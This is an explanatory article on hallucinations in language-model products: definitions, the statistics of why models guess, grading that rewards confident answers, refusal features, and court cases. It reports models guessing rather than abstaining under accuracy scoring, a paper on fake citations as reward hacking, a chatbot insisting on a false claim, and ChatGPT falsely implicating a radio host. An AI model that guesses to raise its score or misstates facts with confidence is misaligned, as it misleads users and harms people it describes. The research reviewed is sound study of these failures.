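# Hallucinations in generative AI products and the guardrails developers add against them

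## How a language model answers, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies build chatbots, search assistants, writing tools and coding tools on such models. Sometimes a model answers a question with a fluent, specific statement that has no basis, such as a made-up birthday, court case or refund rule. Researchers call this a hallucination. Developers try to stop hallucinations with guardrails, which are anything they add around a model to prevent, catch or soften bad output. How well a guardrail works depends on how the model produces its answers and on what the developer counts as a hallucination, since researchers use the word in several incompatible ways.

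### From prompt to answer

The prompt consists of the user's question and any text the product adds to it. Software first splits the prompt into tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines tokens as atomic units such as a word or a piece of a word. The pieces need not be ones a reader would recognise. For example, a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

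The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.97, with the other 0.03 spread thinly over thousands of alternatives. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

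P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A setting called temperature makes each pick more or less random.

No step in this loop checks whether the answer is true. If the training text contained one clear answer, the model tends to give it most of the probability. The model still outputs a full set of probabilities when there was no clear answer, and the software picks from them as usual. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are valid dates, but his birthday is in autumn.

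Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. They run the same loop for longer, but the extra text can help. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and answered 1.

### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages in which companies set these weights. In pretraining, the company feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For text, the model assigns probabilities to the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result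 is a base model, which imitates text. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer or with more questions, as a quiz page would.

Post-training turns this imitator into an assistant. Developers train the model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning). They also reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning), using human preferences or automatic checks, such as whether a sum is correct. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on conversations in which the model plays only the assistant. Post-training should also teach the model not to output confident falsehoods, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it only partly succeeds because the usual tests reward guessing.

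### The layers of a product

Users seldom interact with a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A company can also build a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's model. If a furniture retailer commissions such a chatbot, the retailer is the client, the software firm that builds it is the developer, and the shopper who types a question is the user. The developer rents the model from the model provider.

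| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions on tone, on topics and on what to do when no answer is at hand | The developer, usually to the client's brief |
| Documents | Put facts into the prompt, such as a returns policy or a price list | The client supplies them and the developer builds the search that selects them; some products let users upload their own |
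| Model | Turns the whole prompt into an answer | The provider trains it; the developer chooses it and adjusts its settings |
| Output filter | Checks the finished answer and passes, changes or blocks it | The developer, though the provider may run filters too |
| Interface | Shows the answer, with or without source links and warnings | The developer and the client |

OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. It reserves the name "system message" for its own instructions and calls the developer's a "developer message", though most of the trade calls the developer's standing instructions the system prompt. Text that a tool fetches has no authority by default, so the model can use a retrieved web page to inform an answer but should ignore any commands in it. Users may not know that the developer's instructions exist, so a shopper who receives a false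 refund rule can't easily tell whether the model invented it, the client's policy page was wrong, or the system prompt required the model to answer every question. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company's rules describe the model, while memory, monitoring and policy enforcement belong to other parts of the product.

### Two definitions

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the word "hallucination" entered the study of language models through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, true or not. Once people began to question models without supplying a document, the word came to cover factual error in general. Its definition still varies. *What Hallucinations Have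 We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors it also surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work.

One of the two definitions that matter most for anyone building a product comes from Kalai and colleagues, who define a hallucination as "a plausible falsehood". They divide all plausible responses into valid ones and errors by comparing them with facts about the world. A response containing one or more falsehoods is an error, and "I don't know" counts as valid.

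The rival definition compares the output with the model's sources. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or with the input. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a harder test built on longer conversations, defines it as output supported by neither the knowledge stored in the model nor the documents in the prompt. On this view, a model that repeats a popular myth from its training data has made a factual error without hallucinating.

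Both definitions are hard to apply. Checking whether an answer is false requires an outside authority on what is true, which Bang and colleagues note can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. Checking whether an answer is supported requires knowing what the model learned, and outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues therefore ask about Wikipedia articles, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned the same subject from other pages, so an answer that doesn't match Wikipedia may still be supported by the training data. They instead require the model to cite sources, which a checker can read.

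The choice of definition would matter less if all the sources were correct. Kalai and colleagues note that their mathematical results carry over to the rival definition because they assume error-free training data, and data that contain only true statements cannot support a false one. Real sources contain errors, so the definitions differ on false statements that some source supports. They also differ on true statements that no source supports. A company that is responsible for its product's answers has reason to worry about both. A working definition for product builders can therefore combine the two and count as a hallucination any plausible statement by a model that is false or that nothing the model learned or was given supports.

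This is broad, but some writers go much further. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) also includes flattery, oversimplification and the false impression that everyone agrees in its taxonomy. A lawyer may want these faults under one heading, but a developer probably does not, because a filter that compares an answer with a price list will not catch flattery.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

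An older usage, still found in research, sorts hallucinations by their relation to the source text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that readers cannot verify from it. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives an example of each. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If a summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention, the addition is extrinsic, whether or not it is true.

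Bang and colleagues redefined intrinsic hallucinations as output inconsistent with the input, a category that now includes unsupported additions, and extrinsic hallucinations as output inconsistent with the training data. In their example of an extrinsic hallucination, a user asks a model to describe Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and the model describes its collection of novels. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) pairs three of the HalluLens tests with a separate one for answers based on supplied documents, so the newer distinction has seen some use. It also suits product builders, because they can check an intrinsic hallucination against a document they hold, whereas the evidence against an extrinsic one could be anywhere in the training data or missing from it.

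### The case for "confabulation"

Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", which describes how some patients with dementia or brain injury fill gaps in memory with false details without noticing. The three concede that fewer people understand this word. The US standards agency NIST still adopted it in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which lists "confabulation" as a risk of generative AI and defines it as confidently stated but erroneous or false content. In one survey that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of the researchers favored "fabrication".

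Replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" has not brought agreement, because "confabulation" now has narrower technical meanings that conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. Kim and colleagues reserve the term for errors that persist through every rewording and change of settings. They call an error that some rewording or setting corrects a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib error is therefore a confabulation under the first definition but not the second. "Hallucination" is at least widely recognised, and Liu and colleagues think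 it is too entrenched to replace.

### Neighbouring faults

Lying requires an intention to deceive, and *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* uses this to distinguish it from confabulation, in which people usually believe their false memories. The distinction is harder to make for a model. Liu and colleagues want to exclude "incentive errors" from the definition of hallucination. In these errors, a model may register its own uncertainty, but training or prompting has pushed it towards confident answers. The exclusion is odd because Kalai and colleagues hold that such incentives make hallucinations persist after post-training. It is also hard to apply because Liu and colleagues' proposed formal test uses only the claims in the output, which look the same whatever produced them.

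Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning errors count as hallucinations. Fan and colleagues treat "1+1=3" as faulty reasoning, not hallucination. Kalai and colleagues classify a miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as an intrinsic hallucination because the answer contradicts the prompt. For models that act, Liu and colleagues offer a usable distinction between hallucination and bad planning. An agent hallucinates if it tries to click a "Submit" button that isn't on the page, but it plans badly if it understands the page correctly and clicks the wrong button.

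Other faults start in the material that reaches the model. In faulty retrieval, the search fetches the wrong document, such as the returns policy for sofas when the shopper asked about mattresses, and the model reports it accurately. With outdated data, the facts have changed since training. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo instead of Paris. They call this a failure of factuality and not a hallucination, since the answer matches the training data. The working definition does count it as a hallucination, because the answer is false and misleads the user, but the model invented nothing and a newer document would correct the error.

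Openly uncertain answers and requested fiction are not hallucinations, though they can look like them. Kim and colleagues put answers such as "I am not sure but maybe" in a separate category, even when the guess that follows is wrong, because the wording shows the reader that it may be wrong. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that an explicit instruction can override, such as a novelist's request for a fictional village.

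### Hard cases

Liu and colleagues offer a method that makes borderline cases easier to judge. Before judging an output, the evaluator specifies a reference world (what counts as true for this task), a view (how much of that world the model could see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). The evaluator then splits the output into separate claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. For example, a prompt might give Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and ask where he lives. If the model responds that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, it contradicts the prompt but is right about the real world. Whether it hallucinated depends on whether the evaluator chose the prompt or the real world as the reference.

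Definitions differ on whether a lucky guess is a hallucination. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot has no document with opening hours, outputs "nine to six", and happens to be right. This is a valid answer by the standard of Kalai and colleagues. It is a hallucination by the standard of Fan and colleagues, since nothing supports it, and Šekrst likewise cites a definition that covers unverifiable responses even where parts of them match reality by coincidence. The stricter definition is more useful to a developer because a lucky guess comes from the same process as the wrong ones, and a model that guesses birthdays at random will be right only about once in 365 tries.

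A model can also cite a real source for a claim that the source does not contain. Fan and colleagues show a model output stating that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists and the citation details are correct, but the paper describes questions chosen to have answers that should not change over time. Fan and colleagues therefore check both whether the reference exists and whether it supports the content, and they count the claim as a hallucination if it fails either check. This applies even when the claim is true on other grounds, because the citation falsely implies that the source supports it. An unsupported claim with a real citation is harder to catch than an invented reference, because a reader who clicks the link finds a genuine paper and may well stop there.

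A model can repeat a false statement from a document without hallucinating, if the user asked what the document says. Bang and colleagues give a model a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and ask where, according to the document, the games took place. The correct answer is "Mars". "Paris" is true but counts as a hallucination, because the question made the document the reference world. Likewise, a summary that accurately reports a wrong returns policy is not a hallucination when the user asked for a summary. But if a shopper asks how long she has to return a table, the reference world is the shop's actual policy, and the same sentence becomes a plausible falsehood. The model did the same thing in both cases, so the client has to correct the page.

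Suppose a client asks for an advertisement for a coffee brand, and the model writes about a grandmother who roasted beans over a wood fire, then adds that the coffee won a gold medal in 2024. The client supplied neither detail. If the brief asked for a little story, the model was free to invent the grandmother, as it would be in fiction. The medal is a hallucination unless the client's material supports it, because customers will read it as a fact about the product. The grandmother may also be a hallucination if the text presents her as the company's founder. A brief that lists which facts are fixed and which details the model may invent resolves most of these questions in advance, and an output filter can check the text against it.

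## Why a model answers when it does not know

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots declined to answer or asked for more context.

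A preprint from September 2025 and its later version in *Nature* explain statistically why a model answers when it does not know. Writing valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a text is valid. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot judge statements about them, and pretraining leaves it with errors. Post-training does not remove all of these errors, because the tests developers use to compare their models give no credit for "I don't know".

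### Writing valid text and judging it

Kalai and colleagues begin by treating the model as a judge. They imagine a test, "Is It Valid", in which half the items are valid texts, in the proportions in which the training data would contain them, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training. It counts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that wrote only valid text, in the right proportions, would do well on the test. So where a model judges badly, it must also write badly, and the theorem puts a number on this:

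err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the error rate, the probability that the model's own output is an error.
- err_iiv is the misclassification rate, the share of test items that the model judges wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of erroneous ones. A question about a birthday has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the term is about 0.5%.
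- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the share of such texts in the source of the training data.

The factor of two comes from how the test mixes its items. If the model classifies a wrong date as valid, it gives that date a probability above 1/|E|, but the date makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The model can also classify valid texts as invalid, which means it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model must still give the texts below this threshold as much total probability as they have in the training data. The few valid texts among them can hold at most 1/|E| each, so most of that probability goes to errors.

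Suppose the training text never mentions one person's birthday, and that text about birthdays always gives a date. A calibrated model then gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid and gets the valid half of the test wrong. The misclassification rate is 50%, δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 50% − 0.5%, or 99.5%. The true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

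The bound is useful mainly when δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining tends to keep it small. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, so training would make that correction. This fits OpenAI's published data on GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and clearly less so after reinforcement learning.

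### Facts that follow no pattern

Models rarely make errors that they can learn to recognise. They seldom break the rules of spelling and grammar, for example, because those rules recur in millions of documents. When a model miscounts the letters in a word such as "DEEPSEEK", it does so because the model is poor, and a better one fixes the problem. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to learn each one separately, and a better model doesn't help if the date is missing from its training data.

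Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once indicates how often the model will encounter a fact it has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong.

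The birthdays the model saw once are used to estimate the share it never saw, on which it can only guess. The model may still be right about the ones it saw once. The 20% applies to questions in the same mix as the training text, so a product whose users ask mostly about obscure people will probably make more errors.

The full theorem subtracts a few correction terms. With sr as the share of examples whose fact appears once and N as the number of training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

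err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For a perfectly calibrated model trained on a million examples, the term in N alone lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate by about 12 percentage points, from 20% to about 8%. With a billion examples, the term is only half a point and the minimum is about 19%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than roughly sr, so the estimate is close to exact for large training sets.

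Kalai and colleagues discuss two examples, capital cities and academic references, and their rule fits only the first. Almost every country's capital appears many times in the training text, so the rule's lower bound on errors falls to zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Academic references should be similar, since authors advertise their papers on web pages, CVs and preprint servers, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. They attribute this to a poor model, in the sense that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That may well be right, but it means that counting facts seen once can't predict one of the most troublesome kinds of hallucination.

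Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the rule by training simple word-pair models, small enough to control completely, on 10,000 film facts (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year). They varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The direction matches the theory, but at that rate a 20% share of once-seen facts would produce only about 10% hallucinations. This is consistent with the theorem because the models became less calibrated as the share rose, and miscalibration lowers the bound.

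To make use of that term, the researchers fine-tuned T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end. This made the model overconfident about the repeated facts, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40% with no lasting loss of accuracy. In two versions of GPT-2, the rate fell by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came at the start. Repetition at the end made these models hallucinate more. The results support the general relationship better than they support any particular training method. The study also wasn't fully independent, since the journal's listed reviewers have the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original theorem.

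### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that survive post-training to how the field scores its tests. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model with no information about someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average by naming a date, and nothing by abstaining. The general proof is that if some answer would earn the point, at least one answer has a positive chance of earning it, so the best guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know."

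"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know." The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair response containing hallucinations earns 5 or 6.

A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions shows the effect on a ranking. Each model received each question twice, once alone and once with a note saying that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should make its best guess.

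| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini ranks first on a leaderboard that counts correct answers, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers as the other model. When both models guess, their scores are almost equal. They seem to have about the same knowledge, but they differ in how readily they answer when they don't know.

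The same scoring can discourage a developer from adding a guardrail. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. All four models lost accuracy. A company that chooses its models by accuracy would reject the change. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question.

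### Whether calibrated models must hallucinate

Kalai and Vempala published the original theorem in 2024 in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate". In the theorem, a calibrated model is one that reproduces the frequencies of its training text, which is narrower than the everyday sense of a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose again that text about birthdays always gives a date, and that a model answers every birthday question with "I don't know". The model never errs and is honest by everyday standards, but by the theorem's standard it is as miscalibrated as possible, with δ equal to 1, because the training text contains no such answers. The bound is then below zero, so it rules nothing out.

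Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that after post-training, models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated." The theorem therefore constrains base models, but not a finished product whose output differs from the training text in the right places.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that in the 2024 framework a model cannot avoid hallucinating simply by being miscalibrated. Suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements and a billion statements that the training data don't contain, each equally likely to be true. Any one of the billion then has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Whether the model spreads its probability over many of these unseen statements or puts it all on one, the statement it produces is almost certainly false, so only a model that never goes beyond its training data is safe from hallucinating.

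This result depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. That assumption fits birthdays but not arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum it never saw. The framework also leaves out prompts and does not treat abstention as a special case. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new statements. For developers, this suggests that random miscalibration is useless, but that it can help to have a model abstain on facts without a pattern or look them up.

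### Models that reason or search

Kalai and colleagues argue that their analysis of base models is still relevant to current products, which often reason at length or search the web before they answer. The analysis, they say, doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on any particular kind of neural network. They add that the incentive to guess remains when a model can search. If the search finds nothing conclusive, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing. Search may also not help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

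The reply is stronger on incentives than on the bound. The pretraining theorem concerns questions drawn from the same source as the training data, and a model given a document can copy a fact from it that it could not have learned in training. Reasoning can correct errors that come from a poor model, as it does with letter counting, but it can't recover a date the model never learned. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment were all reasoning models, and their scores on the bare questions imply error rates between about 28% and 47%. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they do show that reasoning alone doesn't stop a model from guessing. Searching also can't answer some questions, such as the birthday of someone who never published it.

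### How much the grading explains

Accuracy scoring clearly rewards guessing, but it is harder to establish how much of the hallucination in finished products results from it. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise scores throughout their work, including when they choose data, training methods and which model to release. This is plausible, but their evidence is a proof about what would be optimal, a survey of tests and a demonstration that the worse model can score higher. None of it measures how different grading would have changed a model during training.

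*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) criticises Kalai and colleagues for naming two causes of invented answers without separating them by experiment. A model may invent an answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because training rewarded it for not abstaining. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but an honest response to each looks different. Any difference in its behaviour is therefore hard to explain by missing knowledge.

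GPT-5-mini's results partly support the paper's explanation that public tests encourage guessing, and partly count against it. The model's wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% when the prompt told it to guess, so a stated incentive has a large effect on a model that has learned to respond to it. But when given only the questions, the same model declined to answer 63% of them, although most leaderboards gave no credit for abstaining at the time. OpenAI evidently could train a model to abstain without waiting for the leaderboards to change. Three of the paper's four authors worked for OpenAI at some point, and an explanation that blames public tests is convenient for a developer.

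Other parts of post-training also affect hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on new facts at first reduced hallucination and later increased it. They also acknowledge that reinforcement learning from human feedback has reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Grading is probably a reason developers have been slow to reward abstention, rather than the sole cause of their models' hallucinations.

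### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several papers claim to prove that no language model can be free of hallucinations. The one that others cite most here, by Xu and colleagues (2024), draws on the theory of what computers can compute. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), the theorems in that paper apply whatever the model's design, training data or prompts. The proof uses a diagonal argument, which starts with a numbered list of all possible models and another of all possible questions. It defines the correct answer to question 1 as something model 1 does not output, the correct answer to question 2 as something model 2 does not output, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once.

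In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) restate the theorem in a stronger form, in which every model hallucinates on infinitely many questions. They argue that this matters little in practice, because infinitely many questions can still have a tiny total probability. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but almost nobody asks them. They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero. So if a real product hallucinates often, the cause must be its data or its algorithm.

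This means the diagonal argument can't excuse hallucinations, but "enough good training data" is a demanding condition. Suzuki and colleagues set aside the case in which the training data differ from the world the model is asked about, as they do when a birthday is missing. Their result concerns what happens when the data suffice, so it is compatible with the bound on facts seen once, which estimates how far the data fall short.

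*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents an impossibility theorem and reviews earlier ones. One of the earlier proofs reduces a model's detection of its own hallucinations to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish, which no general procedure can answer. The paper concludes that this proof is more about the impracticality of exhaustive real-time fact-checking than about how a model produces its answers.

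OpenAI's position is that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions from a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does calculations such as 3 + 8, and otherwise responds "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it has little practical value. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) likewise notes that a system can trivially avoid hallucination by abstaining on every question, so what matters is how many questions it can answer without making errors.

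A model will sometimes be wrong if it must answer every question, but it can avoid this if it is allowed to decline. A company selling a chatbot therefore can't promise both that it will answer every question and that it will never make anything up, though the company can choose how much of one to give up for the other.

### Signals for known and unknown names

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs an internal signal that distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. Researchers have found such signals, often by using a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing.

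Javier Ferrando and colleagues used this tool on Google's Gemma 2 models and found some features that respond to familiar entities, such as famous athletes or films, and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. When the researchers strengthened the "unfamiliar" features, the chat model refused questions about familiar people, and when they strengthened the "familiar" features, it invented details about people who don't exist.

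In 2025 researchers at Anthropic described how such signals could control refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, the model declines by default. A group of features that favours "I can't answer" is active whenever the model plays the assistant, and features for familiar names suppress it. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates the familiar-name features, and the model answers basketball. It declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but when the researchers switched on the familiar-name features by hand, it said that he played chess.

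A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person, so half-recognised names can lead it to invent answers. Suppose a researcher's name appears in many author lists in the training data but her birthday appears nowhere. The name may be familiar enough to stop the model from declining to answer, so it makes up a date. On this account, somewhat familiar names are riskier than completely unknown ones. A chatbot that properly declines questions about a nonexistent sofa might therefore still invent the dimensions of a real but seldom-mentioned one.

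*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) partly supports this picture. It searched 32,768 features in one small model and found a set connected with refusing. One feature in the set produced the word "As" that opened the refusals, and this word carried the causal effect. The search found no common feature behind the wrong answers. The features most associated with them reflected the topic, the phrasing of the question and the format of an attempted answer. This is what one would expect if the model simply makes up an answer when a refusal fails to start.

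The experiment could have missed features that post-training created, because it used an autoencoder built for the base model to study the instruction-tuned version. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports features linked to specific mistakes, some to swapped numbers and others to one entity replacing another. Both results can be true, since a model may have signals for particular kinds of error without having a general signal for making things up. But developers can't count on finding a general signal, at least in small models.

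### Why the answer sounds confident

A person who is unsure of a date often hesitates or speaks vaguely, but a model can state a wrong date as fluently as a right one. Sentences like "She was born on 14 March 1962" appear very often in the training text, so the model can write one about anyone. To get the date right, it must also have learned about that particular person.

The reader also does not see the model's uncertainty. The model's probabilities may be spread over hundreds of dates, but the text shows only the one the software picked. The model then continues from that date as if it were settled, and may add a birthplace to match.

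Post-training could teach the model to express its uncertainty, but several pressures work against this. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy tests reward a specific guess such as "September 30" over a safe answer such as "Sometime in autumn". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that a model trained on their preferences learns to sound sure whether or not it is right. The paper is a weak authority, since it credits a 2023 analysis with findings about tests that appeared later, but the mechanism is plausible. Hedging everything would be no better, because no user would want to read an answer such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th", even though it states its uncertainty accurately.

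## What happens when a product delivers an invented answer

Some people act on a product's confident but invented answers, and others are harmed when it shows strangers something false about them. The consequences for companies have varied widely. An airline had to refund part of a fare and a consultancy returned part of its fee, but OpenAI paid nothing to a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. These outcomes depended more on where the answer appeared, what loss it caused and how the company responded to complaints than on how wrong it was.

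### An airline's refund and a chatbot's promise

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

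In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the only safeguard visible in the record was a link in the chatbot's answer to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal found this insufficient because customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

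The wrong answer in the Air Canada case may not have been an AI hallucination, although many accounts treat it as one and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls the policy fabricated. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT was released. Someone may have entered the wrong rule into a scripted system. The case is still relevant to generative products because the tribunal held that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot.

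In a Chinese case, a user asked a general-purpose chatbot in June 2025 about applying to a university, and it gave inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After the user pasted in information from the university's website, the chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Zhejiang legal newspaper. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan but received no payment.

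The court dismissed the claim. The company had put warnings about inaccurate output on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and had used document retrieval to make the output more reliable. Neither side appealed. The judgment was not public when lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons wrote CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), so outsiders know the court's reasoning largely from its own summary and press reports.

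### False accusations

A hallucination can harm someone who does not use the product. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. Wilson Sonsini (2025), a law firm that defended OpenAI, acknowledges that the summary wrongly included allegations of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and complained in *Plaintiff’s Brief in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* that the output described a nonexistent lawsuit against him. Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first to allege defamation by a chatbot.

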